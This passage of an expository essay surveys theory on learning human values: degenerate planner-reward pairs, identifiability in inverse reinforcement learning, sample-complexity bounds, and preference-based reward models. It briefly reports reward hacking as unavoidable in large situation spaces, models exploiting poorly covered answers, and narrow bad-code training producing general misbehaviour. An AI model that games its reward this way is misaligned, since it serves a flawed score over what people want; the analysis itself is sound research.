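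What one fixed model can compute depends on what happens when its context window fills up. Cui and colleagues show that if the system replaces old text with a short summary, its total memory is constant. It therefore cannot check additions of unlimited length. If it keeps the whole text in a queue, reading from the front and adding new tokens at the back, its memory is proportional to the length of the input. If it has an external memory that it can read and write freely, it can be Turing complete. A system that runs Python programs can also be Turing complete, however weak its transformer is.

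A person without pen and paper couldn't check endless additions either, so losing Turing completeness is no reason to think that a model cannot represent human judgment. Results about bounded tasks are more relevant. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) restates earlier proofs for such tasks, showing that a transformer can imitate a given machine within stated limits on time and memory.

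### From the brain to a network

The best argument that a network can represent human values starts from the brain. A person judges a case in finite time with a finite brain. If a finite number of elementary operations can reproduce what the brain does to whatever accuracy matters, then a circuit for it exists, and Kratsios and colleagues' construction turns that circuit into a network of comparable size. Much the same reasoning applies to acting on values, because some people do act on theirs.

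This argument is better than the one from universal approximation because it limits the size of the network needed. A case described in 20 words takes roughly 1,000 bits, and a table of verdicts for every text of that length would have more than 10^300 entries. No brain holds such a table, so whatever people do when they judge must be far more compact, though it may still be very large, and nobody knows how large. The number of sequential steps is less of a concern for quick judgments. Neurons rarely fire more than a few hundred times a second, so a verdict that takes two seconds cannot depend on a very long sequence of firings. Slow deliberation can involve much longer sequences, and a model may need to write out intermediate steps to match it.

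The argument assumes that computers can imitate every physical process the brain depends on. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), who argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that human-level AI is impossible, call the general principle behind this assumption a conjecture. They add that nobody could measure the state of the roughly 10^26 particles in a brain, but a network can be capable of representing a function even if nobody can find the right weights. They also accept that "representational capacity is not the bottleneck". Their main objection is that human behavior and its surroundings keep changing, so past data are a poor guide and there may be no stable function to approximate. The unreliability of past data is a problem for learning. Defining the target more exactly, for instance as the verdicts that a certain group would give this year on written cases, can address the lack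 of a stable function.

The check fails if the target is not definite. If "human values" means what people would conclude after unlimited reflection, no brain has ever computed the answer, and the reflection might never reach a conclusion. The check also fails if the input leaves out something the verdict depends on. A judge who watches a witness's face may give different verdicts in two cases with identical transcripts, and no function of the transcript can match both. Random variation in the judge's verdicts is less serious, since a network can represent the probability of each verdict instead.

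This check will rarely decide the argument when the target is present-day human judgments on fully described cases. To win on this point, a pessimist has to name a particular architecture and a judgment it cannot represent. One example is a single weighted sum, which cannot represent the rule about two equal claims. Another is a shallow transformer that must answer immediately about a long chain of contract clauses.

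## Checking that the data settle the answer

Even if a network can represent a person's values, they may not be identifiable, because several different sets of values may fit unlimited examples equally well. In that case, a larger network or a faster computer won't help. Choosing between them requires a new kind of data or an assumption from outside the data.

Sometimes one more example is enough to settle the answer. A ruling on the boxing match would show whether the judge forbids harm or lack of consent. Inferring values from behavior is harder, because even a record of what a person would do in every possible situation would not determine their values. This matters for inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for inferring a reward function from someone's behavior. A reward function gives situations or actions numerical scores that represent what the person wants.

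### A planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a pair (p, R). The reward function R scores each action in each situation between −1 and 1. The planner p is a function that turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy:

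π = p(R)

Armstrong and Mindermann separate this problem from any shortage of data by supposing that the observer already knows π and the environment perfectly, so watching the person for longer would add nothing. A pair (p, R) fits the behavior if p(R) = π, and the observer must find the right pair among those that fit.

Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p gives p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function. Conversely, any planner that can produce π produces it from some reward function. Behavior alone therefore rules out no reward function, and it rules out only the planners that cannot produce that behavior.

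The planner in the proof is an absurd description of a person, but it is consistent with the behavior, so the reason for rejecting it has to come from something other than the behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's point that no description of how things are implies how they ought to be without a further premise.

### Salad and cake

Suppose a diner always says "I want salad" and then, offered both, eats cake. At least five pairs fit this behavior, and they would have an AI do quite different things:

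| Planner | Reward function | What an AI maximizing this reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| Eats what is best, says what sounds good | Cake 1, salad −1 | Serve cake |
| Says what is best, gives in to temptation | Salad 1, cake −1 | Serve salad and hide the cake |
| Indifferent: behaves the same way under any reward function | 0 for everything | Nothing in particular |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the diner in fact does, 0 for anything else | Serve cake and keep the diner asking for salad |
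| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the diner in fact does, 0 for anything else | Serve salad and stop the diner asking for it |

Most people would take the first two pairs seriously. Armstrong and Mindermann call the other three "degenerate pairs", and anyone can construct them for any policy π. They write them as (p_π, 0), (p_g, R_π) and (−p_g, −R_π), where R_π is the reward for doing whatever π does and −p is the planner that treats every reward function as its negative.

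Armstrong and Mindermann show that acting cautiously does little to help an AI that cannot rule out any reward function. They use a bound that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017. The regret of a policy is how far its expected total reward falls short of the best achievable total. If M is the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function, then every policy has regret of at least M/2 under some reward function.

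Pairing a reward function with its negative shows why. Take an R under which the gap between the best and worst possible totals is M. The AI's regret under R is the best total minus its own total. Under −R the signs flip, so its regret is its own total minus the worst total, both measured by R. The two regrets add up to M, so at least one of them is M/2 or more.

For the diner's meal, M is 2, the gap between rewards of 1 and −1. An AI that always serves cake has a regret of 2 if the diner wants salad. An AI that ignores everything the diner said and did and flips a coin has an expected regret of at most 1. This is half of M, the best guarantee the bound allows.

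### Why simplicity does not settle it

In the judge example, a preference for simple rules, known as Occam's razor, was enough to make learning possible. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that the same preference does not remove the degenerate pairs. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, or shortest program length, written K.

Any pair that fits contains a full description of the behavior, since applying p to R gives π. A program for the pair therefore becomes a program for π with a short addition:

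K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + a small constant

In the other direction, a program for π becomes a program for the indifferent pair if we add an instruction to ignore the reward function and set it to zero:

K(p_π, 0) ≤ K(π) + a small constant

These show that no pair that fits can be much simpler than the indifferent one. The greedy and anti-greedy pairs also need only a few extra instructions, so all three are close to the minimum complexity.

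Armstrong and Mindermann then argue that a sensible pair is considerably more complex, because it has to specify which parts of the behavior are mistakes and how large they are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods. A sensible pair has to include how strong this bias is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part of the argument as a conjecture. One objection is that human behavior is complex too. If people act by pursuing goals imperfectly, the shortest program for their behavior might have to include those goals, and the sensible pair would then be near the minimum complexity too.

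Even if the objection is right, simplicity is a poor way to choose between a pair and its negative. If (p, R) fits the data, then (−p, −R) also fits, because the two minus signs cancel, and writing them takes only a few symbols. For example, the negative of an honest but weak-willed diner who wants salad is a diner who wants cake and always states the opposite of the truth.

The argument depends on the language the programs are written in. For any two languages, the complexities they assign differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Someone could design a language in which the true pair has the one-character program "0" and every other pair needs an enormous program. Choosing the simplest pair would then give the right answer, but only because the designer had built it in. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which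 operations such as negating a reward function take little code. What makes a language reasonable is an open question. A standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit, so even a ten-bit difference would favor one pair over its negative by about 1,000 to 1. But a different reasonable language could reverse a difference that small, so it is not evidence about the person.

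Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much. If the measure includes both running time and length, the indifferent pair still scores well, because it runs about as fast as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but would still allow mixtures that use the indifferent pair in some situations and the greedy pair in others.

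### Assumptions from outside the data

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that learning people's preferences requires normative assumptions, not that it is hopeless. These are assumptions about what people want or how rational they are that observation alone cannot supply. *Normative assumptions* considers the assumption that people are always right when they express regret. If the diner regrets the cake every time, this assumption rules out the explanation that the diner wanted it all along. Simplicity then becomes useful, because a planner that is rational about some things and perverse about others takes longer to describe than a consistent one. However, the data do not show that the assumption about regret is true, and people sometimes express regret just to be polite.

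People already make such assumptions about one another. Most of us can tell when a friend has made a mistake, and we often agree about it, although we too see only behavior. The theorem applies to both people and machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that we share assumptions we did not learn from observation. This supports the optimists, because it means the missing information exists in human brains and affects what people say and write. But people agree only partially. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways, and other research in which people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument.

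Asking people what they want, or letting an AI read what they have written, doesn't by itself settle what they value, because to an observer with no assumptions, speech is just more behavior. An AI could predict every word of a psychology textbook without treating any of it as true, just as we can predict a dishonest politician's speech without believing it. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, hopes that a few labeled examples of biases and preferences could give an AI a rough idea of what a preference is, so that it could then use the rest of human writing as evidence. In Armstrong's pessimistic scenario, the examples don't generalize, because some biases resemble preferences more than they resemble other biases. For example, paying more after seeing a high number looks formally much like having a taste for something.

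A commenter on Armstrong's essay suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. The diner might eat the cake but approve of an assistant that puts it away, and that difference would be a clue to where the bias lies. We would then need fewer assumptions, though we would still have to assume that approval is less biased than behavior.

We could also look inside the person. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money and think that her cards probably beat Bob's. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, from his confident play, that his cards are better. The two reward functions are exact opposites, but both lead her to call. If we could read Alice's decision procedure, we could check whether it used the cards or Bob's manner. But we would first have to know which parts of her brain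 represent the cards and which represent Bob, and that requires assumptions too.

The theorem does not apply to targets that need only prediction, because it starts from an observer who already predicts perfectly. Suppose the target is how a particular group would answer the question "Did the diner make a mistake?" Enough of the group's answers, covering all the kinds of cases that matter, would settle the target. The group's normative assumptions are then part of the function to be learned. Much of the optimism about language models concerns targets like this one, and the theorem is not an objection to that optimism.

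The group's verdicts can be wrong about what the diner truly wants only if there is a fact about what the diner wants. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* (2019), Armstrong argues that a person's preferences are an interpretation we choose to place on them, not a fact about the world. If Armstrong is right, there is no hidden true reward function for the verdicts to get wrong, but someone still has to decide whose interpretation an AI should use.

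### What remains ambiguous under a fixed planner

Most practical methods avoid the general problem by assuming a particular planner. The simplest assumption is that people always act optimally. A common alternative is Boltzmann rationality, in which better actions are more likely but mistakes still happen:

Pr(action a in situation s) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a))

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect after taking action a and then acting as well as possible, and a larger β means fewer mistakes. A third model, maximal causal entropy, assumes that people pursue reward while keeping their choices as random as they can without giving up too much of it.

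*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) analyses which reward functions remain possible given different kinds of data, including demonstrations and comparisons between sequences of actions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) extends the analysis. If people are Boltzmann-rational, many reward functions remain possible even with unlimited data, but they all rank all policies in the same order in the environment where the data came from, so an AI that acts only in that environment can use any of them. If people act optimally, the data show which policies are best but usually not how the others rank.

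The ambiguity becomes serious when the environment changes. Suppose a café's surprise dessert is cake half the time and fruit half the time, and a customer always orders coffee instead. The customer may value coffee at 0.6, cake at 1 and fruit at 0, which makes the dessert worth 0.5 on average. If the values of cake and fruit were swapped, the average would still be 0.5 and the customer would still order coffee. But if the café starts serving cake nine times out of ten, the dessert is worth 0.9 to a cake lover and 0.1 to a fruit lover, so an AI ordering for the customer needs to know which dessert the customer prefers.

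Skalse and Abate proved a general version of this. Whatever the true reward function is, if the environment's dynamics change at all, some of the reward functions that fit the same behavior differ from each other as much as the paper's measure allows, so they cannot all be close to the true one. No inductive bias can guarantee the right answer, because with any given bias, the AI infers only one reward function from each set of data. If two customers with different tastes produce the same data, the AI will be wrong about at least one of them. It can still be right about the customer it has, if the bias happens to suit that customer.

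Stronger assumptions or more varied data can help. The café problem disappears if the reward depends only on the situation and the action, and not on what happens next, but that assumption is false in the café because customers care about which dessert arrives. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a proof that observing people in environments with sufficiently different dynamics guarantees transfer to new ones, even if the reward function stays partly ambiguous. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) contains a similar result about separating what people want for themselves from their concern for others, which requires observing them in more than one group. Neither result removes the degenerate pairs, since an indifferent planner can reproduce a person's behavior in every environment and every group.

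### Wrong models of human error

Assuming a planner also creates a risk, because the assumption may be false. Suppose the diner eats cake nine times out of ten but wants salad every time. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality will infer that the diner values cake more than salad by (ln 9)/β, or about 2.2/β. This difference is positive for every positive β, so the learner gets the diner's preference backward, and observing more meals like these makes it more confident in the wrong answer.

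*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) defines exactly when a wrong model of behavior still leads to an adequate reward function. Let f be the assumed link from reward to behavior, g the real one and R* the person's true reward function. With unlimited data, the learner infers some reward function R_H for which f(R_H) = g(R*). The model is robust if every such R_H is equivalent to R*, for instance because both have the same best policies.

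By this standard, the assumption that people act optimally is not robust to any error. Boltzmann rationality is more robust, because a learner that assumes it still finds the best policies if people choose the best action more often than any other. The diner does not. To rank all policies correctly, the learner can be wrong only about β.

None of the three standard models tolerates even a slightly wrong discount factor γ, which is the weight a person gives to a reward one step later compared with the same reward now. To see why, pick any function Φ of situations and change the reward for moving from situation s to situation s′ as follows:

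R₂ = R₁ + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole sequence of moves, the added terms cancel except for one that depends only on the starting point, so behavior doesn't change. But if the person's γ is 0.99 and the AI plans with 0.98, the terms no longer cancel. The AI then gets a spurious bonus of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 for reaching a situation where Φ is 1,000. If the real rewards are around 1, the bonus can outweigh them.

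These theorems show that there is no guarantee, but typical errors may be much smaller than the worst ones. Skalse and Abate cite a 2021 experimental study by Lawrence Chan and colleagues, who found that wrong models of human behavior can cause large errors in the inferred reward and that more accurate models reduce them. Better psychology therefore helps, though it doesn't always remove the ambiguity. For example, psychologists have found that people don't discount the future by a constant factor. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) finds that inverse reinforcement learning alone may not adequately describe such people's preferences.

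People also learn as they go, so their early choices may be poor guides to what they want. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied an observer who watches someone improve over time. They proved guarantees for some methods and showed that guarantees are impossible in other cases. The guarantees depend on assumptions about how the person improves, such as that they gradually approach Boltzmann rationality.

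The same questions arise for chatbots, whose developers often train a reward model on people's choices between two answers. The usual formula makes the probability of choosing an answer depend only on the difference between the two answers' rewards. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the choices therefore determine only reward differences, and only for the kinds of answers that people compared. The choices also do not show why people made them. If people consistently choose longer answers, they may value detail or they may mistake length for quality, and a chatbot trained on their choices will write long answers in either case.

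## Counting the examples needed

Unlimited data of the right kind may be enough to determine what someone values, but people can supply only a limited number of judgments. Learning theory can specify how many examples are enough to learn simple classes of rules. Estimates for human values vary by many orders of magnitude, mainly because they are based on different assumptions about what the learner starts with.

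### A guarantee for a finite class

The standard framework for such counts is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which is the source of the earlier definition of learnability, with its tolerated error ε and chance of failure δ. In *Understanding Machine Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) call a hypothesis class PAC learnable if some learning method can meet any ε and δ above zero with a finite number of examples. That number may depend on ε and δ, but it must be enough for every target in the class and every source of cases.

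If the class H has finitely many rules, it is enough to return any rule that agrees with all the examples. To see how many examples this takes, call a rule bad if its error is greater than ε. A bad rule gives the right verdict on a random case with probability less than 1 − ε, so the chance that it is right on m independent cases is at most

(1 − ε)^m ≤ e^(−εm)

There are at most |H| bad rules, where |H| is the size of the class. The chance that any of them survives all m examples is therefore at most |H|e^(−εm). Setting this to be no more than δ and solving for m gives

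m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

With that many examples, there is at least a 1 − δ chance that every surviving rule has an error of ε or less. The proof assumes that the target is in H and that the examples come from the same source as the cases the learner will face later. It puts no limit on how long the search for a surviving rule may take.

### What the judge's rules cost

Suppose the judge from the earlier example permits an act only if certain features are present and certain others are absent. Each of the 20 features is then required, ruled out or ignored, which makes 3^20 possible rules, or about 3.5 billion. With ε and δ both at 0.05, the formula gives

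(21.97 + 3.00) / 0.05 ≈ 500 examples

At one ruling a minute, the judge could provide these in little more than a working day.

If the rule can be anything, ln|H| rises to about 726,817 and the formula gives 14.5 million examples, although only 1,048,576 cases exist. That number is sufficient but larger than necessary. A learner facing a rule with no pattern gets half of the unseen cases wrong on average, so it must see about 90 percent of all cases to reach an error of 5 percent. Because random draws often repeat a case, this takes about 2.4 million draws, roughly a sixth of the number the formula gives.

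The number of examples needed depends on the size of the class only through its logarithm, which is proportional to the number of bits needed to pick out one rule. Greater confidence also takes few extra examples. For the 3.5 billion rules, cutting the chance of failure from 5 percent to 0.01 percent raises the requirement from 500 examples to about 620. But cutting the error from 5 percent to 0.1 percent raises it from 500 to about 25,000.

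Learning takes more examples when the judge is sometimes inconsistent, because no rule fits all the rulings. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove that 2 ln(2|H|/δ)/ε² examples are then enough to come within ε of the best rule in the class. For the same 3.5 billion rules this is about 20,500 examples, and the learner still makes whatever errors the best rule makes.

The formula can also be applied to the guess, quoted earlier from a critic of Pope and Belrose, that human values would fit in less than a gigabyte. There are about 2^(8 billion) programs of up to a gigabyte, so the formula guarantees success after roughly 110 billion yes/no verdicts. Identifying one of the programs with certainty would take at least 8 billion verdicts, because each verdict carries at most one bit. These figures apply to a learner that starts with no idea which programs are likely.

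### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorem shows that no learner, however clever, can do without assumptions about the rule. In Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's version, a learner receives fewer examples than half the number of possible cases. For any such learner, there is a rule and a source of cases on which its error is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, although another learner would get that same rule right. For the judge, the theorem applies to every record of fewer than 524,288 rulings. Wolpert and Macready's 1997 no-free-lunch theorems are rather different results about optimization.

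The proof uses 2m of the cases and every possible rule for them. For any case the learner has not seen, the rules pair off so that the two in each pair differ only on that case. Both rules in a pair produce the same examples, so the learner gives the same answer under both and is wrong under exactly one. Averaged over all the rules, it is therefore wrong on half of the unseen cases. At least half of the 2m cases are unseen, so its average error over all the rules is at least 1/4, and for some rule its average error must be at least that high. An average of 1/4 is possible only if the error reaches 1/8 at least one time in seven.

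Pessimists can't conclude from this theorem that human values are unlearnable. The rule on which a learner fails depends on the learner, and nothing in the proof implies that this rule resembles anyone's morality. The theorem does refute optimists who expect a general enough learner to pick up any values from any data. They have to say which rules the learner considers or prefers, and why human values are among them.

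### Learning from comparisons

When developers train a chatbot's reward model on choices between two answers, they usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which each answer has a reward r and

Pr(a person prefers answer A to answer B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. An answer whose reward is 1 higher wins 73 percent of the time, and one whose reward is 3 higher wins 95 percent.

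Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyze the case in which the reward is a weighted sum of d known features of the answer. The learner picks the weights that make the observed choices most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. After n comparisons, with probability at least 1 − δ,

error ≤ C √((d + ln(1/δ)) / n)

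where C is a constant that does not depend on n. The error here is the typical (root-mean-square) mistake in the predicted difference between two answers' rewards, taken over the pairs that people compared.

If we ignore C and δ, the error scales as √(d/n). Bringing √(d/n) down to 0.1 takes 100 comparisons per feature. That is 2,000 comparisons for 20 features and 409,600 for 4,096 features, a common width for the last layer of a mid-sized language model. Halving √(d/n) takes four times as many comparisons. The real error depends on C, so these numbers are more useful for comparing problems than for deciding how much data to collect.

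### Covering the situations that matter

The bound limits error only on pairs like the ones raters compared, so errors on other kinds of pairs can be large even when the bound is small. If raters never see a pair in which one answer reveals a secret and the other keeps it, the learned weight for revealing secrets could be very wrong, and a million more comparisons of the same sort would not correct it.

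Thin coverage is dangerous too, because a chatbot trained on the learned reward is pushed toward answers that score highly. If an odd kind of answer appears in only one comparison and happens to win, maximum likelihood may give it a very high reward, and the chatbot will then favor it over answers that have won thousands of comparisons. Zhu and colleagues prove that, for any number of comparisons, there is a case in which the answers chosen this way fall short of the best ones by at least 0.1 in average reward.

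The remedy is to be pessimistic by giving lower scores to answers that the data cover poorly. With this adjustment, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to √(d/n) if the comparisons cover good answers well enough. Developers already do something similar when they penalize a chatbot for moving far from its original behavior during training. The number of comparisons is therefore informative only alongside a description of what people compared. Developers may do better to count whole requirements, such as keeping secrets, than single examples.

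### The alignment dimension

An AI may not need to learn everything about people's values to act acceptably. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) studies a system that leaves a language model unchanged and chooses among its answers. For each prompt, the model writes k candidates, and each is acceptable with probability at least γ. The system trains on m prompts whose candidates people have labeled acceptable or unacceptable. On new prompts, it has to pick an acceptable candidate with probability at least 1 − ε.

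The number of examples needed depends on the class of reward functions that might be the true one. The class "alignment shatters" a set of answer pairs, each responding to some prompt, if, for every way of choosing one answer from each pair, some reward function in the class accepts all the chosen answers and rejects all the others. A learner that knows people's verdicts on some of these pairs can then infer nothing about the rest. The class's alignment dimension is the largest number of pairs it can shatter. Hanneke and colleagues prove that a finite number of examples is enough exactly when this dimension is finite.

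If the answers are the judge's 1,048,576 acts and any rule is allowed, the dimension is 524,288, because the acts can be divided into that many separate pairs. If the rules are limited to the 3.5 billion made of required and ruled-out features, the dimension is at most 31, because shattering d pairs requires at least 2^d different rules and 2^32 is more than 3.5 billion.

The learning method in the proof trains a comparator to pick the acceptable answer when exactly one of a pair is acceptable. It then runs a tournament that compares every pair of candidates. If the comparator makes no mistakes on pairs with exactly one acceptable answer, each acceptable candidate beats all the unacceptable ones. An unacceptable candidate can beat only other unacceptable ones, so it has fewer wins than any acceptable candidate. Apart from logarithmic factors, the method needs about (k²/ε)(d + ln(1/δ)) labeled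 prompts.

Learning to choose acceptable answers can take far fewer examples than learning the reward function itself. Suppose everyone accepts a polite refusal to every request, but people's views about helping follow no pattern. Those views can't be predicted for new requests, yet the alignment dimension is zero. The system can refuse whenever a refusal is among the candidates. If all the candidates help and at least one is acceptable, then helping must be acceptable, so the system can choose any of them. Such a system is not very useful, but it counts as acceptable because answers are scored only as acceptable or unacceptable.

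There is also a lower bound. If d is greater than 4mk², every learner has some problem on which its error is at least 1/8 with probability at least 2/7. With a dimension of one million and ten candidates per prompt, a learner therefore needs at least 2,500 labeled prompts in the worst case. To prove this, Hanneke and colleagues choose the reward function, the prompts and the language model to make learning as hard as possible. They spread the prompts evenly over the shattered pairs and make the right answer in each pair independent of the others. Human verdicts are related to one another, since someone who condemns one theft will probably condemn the next. The theory also assumes that the true reward function is in the class, and it leaves open the case of real-valued rewards, which are behind most preference data.

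### Many objectives and many people

Aran Nayebi, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, counts bits of communication instead of examples. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) introduced a model in which people and AIs exchange messages until they agree. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) considers N such agents and M objectives. Each objective assigns a score between 0 and 1 to every state of a task. The agents start with different beliefs about which state is true, and they must exchange messages until, with high probability, any two of them expect scores within ε of each other for every objective.

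Nayebi proves that for some objectives and starting beliefs, any method of communication needs a number of bits that grows at least as fast as

M N² log(1/ε)

The bound holds even for perfectly rational agents with unlimited computing power. Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is "inherently intractable" and recommends agreeing on a short list of objectives instead.

That conclusion depends on how large M is. With 1,000 objectives, ten agents and ε = 0.01, the expression comes to about 660,000 bits, or 83 kilobytes, if we ignore constants. The number of bits becomes impractically large if M is exponentially large, for instance if every possible state of the world needs its own objective. Nayebi offers this as a worst case, and the proof does not show whether human values are anything like it. In a summary for general readers, *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility*,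 Nayebi also notes that AIs have to agree with people but not necessarily with each other, which reduces N² to N.

Other bounds depend on D, the number of states in a task. For a natural class of protocols in which no single message changes beliefs much, the required number of bits grows at least as fast as M N² (Dν + log(1/ε)), where ν measures how far apart the agents' starting beliefs are. D doubles with each yes/no feature added to a state's description, so it quickly becomes very large.

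A further difficulty is that agents with limited computing power learn about each other's beliefs by sampling. If two agents disagree only about an event with a probability of one in a million, they need on the order of a million samples to notice. Nayebi infers that reward hacking, in which an AI exploits errors in its reward to get a high score, is unavoidable somewhere in a large enough space of situations. The resulting advice is to concentrate oversight on situations where mistakes would be dangerous. In Zhu and colleagues' result, the trouble also comes from options that the data barely cover.

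One of Nayebi's formulas gives an upper bound on the number of operations that one particular procedure needs for two agents with limited computing power to agree on a single task. The bound is a number with about 19 trillion digits, but it does not show that agreement has to take that many operations.

### Values through a bottleneck

*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* (2026) argues that people's values can be inferred from behavior only if they pass through a few channels. On this view, evolution had to steer behavior through a few simple signals in the brain, because a small genetic change could then adjust what people want. The inconsistency of human values would be a side effect of this compression and a reason for optimism.

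The essay's numbers come from a 2004 formula by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng for learning from demonstrations:

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

Here m is the number of demonstrations, k is the number of features in the reward function, and γ is now the discount factor, which determines how far ahead the demonstrator plans. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives:

| Planning horizon | 10 features | 1,000 features |
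|---|---|---|
| About 10 steps (γ = 0.9) | 1.2 million | 212 million |
| About 100 steps (γ = 0.99) | 120 million | 21 billion |

Reducing 1,000 features to ten cuts the number of demonstrations needed by a factor of nearly 200. The essay concludes that "we are doomed" if learning complex values takes at least 20 billion samples.

But Abbeel and Ng proved that this many demonstrations are sufficient, not that they are necessary, so the table does not show that complex values are out of reach. If that many were necessary, the bottleneck would not make learning practical, because even ten features would require 120 million demonstrations. The formula also assumes that the learner already has the right features. Newer work gives other guarantees. For example, those in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, 2026) still apply when the learner's model is wrong and need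 no assumptions about exploration. The essay expresses confidence in the direction of the argument but not in the numbers.

It does propose a test. If values have about ten dimensions, predictions of people's choices should improve quickly at first, then level off after about 150 comparisons. The leveling off may be hard to see because an error that scales as √(d/n) falls smoothly. With ten features, √(d/n) is 0.26 at 150 comparisons and 0.13 at 600.

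The essay also cites experiments on language models, including one in which four components of a model's internal activity reproduced nearly all of the effect of training on preferences. A commenter added that training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing bad code, can make it behave badly in general, and that often only one or a few directions in its internal activity control this general bad behavior.

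Another commenter objected that a direction like this works only because the rest of the model already represents what is good and bad, so the direction itself does not contain the concept of goodness. A model probably also has only one or a few directions for "elephant", but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending a single number. The experiments may therefore show that goodness is easy to point to in a trained model, while learning it from scratch could still take a lot of data.

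The same commenter questioned whether simple signals in the brain imply simple values. A brain's learned values depend on a lifetime of experience as well as on its reward signals, so they can be much more complicated than the signals. Any effective learner also needs a preference for simplicity, with or without a genetic bottleneck. The commenter thought human values were small enough to leave room in the brain for other things, but not especially simple.

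### What pretraining changes

Most of these counts start from a learner that knows nothing about people. A language model, however, is pretrained on an enormous amount of human writing before fine-tuning, a shorter stage of training that uses labeled examples of what people want. A commenter on Nayebi's summary suggested that human values might be very complex yet almost entirely deducible from the pretraining text. Fine-tuning would then only have to point the model to them.

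Nayebi replied that the lower bound still applies with pretraining. A short pointer is enough only if pretraining has already narrowed down the possibilities, and the bits needed for that count toward the total. The commenter accepted this but pointed out that 30 trillion tokens of text contain about 10^15 bits, more than the network can store, and that some bits are much easier to obtain than others.

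The two positions are compatible, because Nayebi was counting all the information and the commenter was asking how much of it people still have to provide deliberately. If pretraining left the judge's apprentice with 1,000 plausible rules, and the judge's rule was one of them, the finite-class formula would give about 200 as the number of rulings needed, instead of 14.5 million. Most of the learning would have happened during pretraining, which the figure of 200 does not include.

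Zhu and colleagues' bound also covers only part of the learning, because it treats the d features as given. In practice, they usually come from a pretrained language model with its last layer removed. If pretraining produces features of which only 20 of the 4,096 matter for people's choices, and the learner can tell which 20, the number of comparisons needed falls from 409,600 to 2,000. Features that resemble the ones people use might reduce the number further.

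Needing only a few fine-tuning examples is therefore weak evidence that human values are simple, because the model may already have learned most of what it needed. If pretraining has ruled out the judge's actual rule, or made it very unlikely, the apprentice may learn a rule that fits all 200 rulings but is wrong about something they did not cover.

### When the bounds are too loose

For a whole neural network, these bounds usually give a far larger number of examples than is needed in practice. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David show how to apply the finite-class bound to a model with d weights stored at 64 bits each. About 128d/ε² examples are then enough to bring the error within ε of the best in the class. A network with a million weights would need 51 billion examples by this formula for ε = 0.05. Yet networks of about this size learn to read handwritten digits with more than 98 percent accuracy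 from 60,000 images.

The bound is loose because it has to hold for every target and for every set of weights that fits the data. Kawaguchi and Huang's 18-layer network fitted 50,000 random labels perfectly. A network that flexible could also fit 50,000 correct labels and still be wrong about most new images. Gradient descent usually finds weights that do better on new images, but a bound based only on what the network can represent doesn't reflect that.

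Worst-case lower bounds can mislead in the opposite direction, because they may describe problems that nobody faces. A yes/no verdict provides at most one bit of information, and this limit is more dependable, as long as we also count the information the model already had.

To predict how many examples a particular network needs, developers can train it on samples of increasing size and measure its error on new cases. Suppose the error is 20 percent after 5,000 verdicts, 14 percent after 10,000 and 10 percent after 20,000. If the trend continues, it will reach 5 percent after about 80,000. This forecast is not backed by a proof and applies only to new cases from the same source, but it reflects the network's pretraining and inductive bias.

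## Checking that training can find the answer in reasonable time

Training may fail to find the judge's rule even with enough examples, and parity is the clearest case. A small network can compute a parity rule, and a few examples are enough to identify it, but gradient descent usually fails to find the rule once it depends on enough features.

### A small network and a few examples

Suppose the judge secretly picks a set S of the 20 features and forbids an act exactly when it has an odd number of the features in S. Changing any one of these then reverses the verdict, whatever the other features are. There are 2^20 such rules, one for each possible S.

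A network can easily represent any of them. Let z be the number of features in S that an act has, and write [t]₊ for a hidden unit that outputs t if t is positive and 0 otherwise. If S contains three features, the formula

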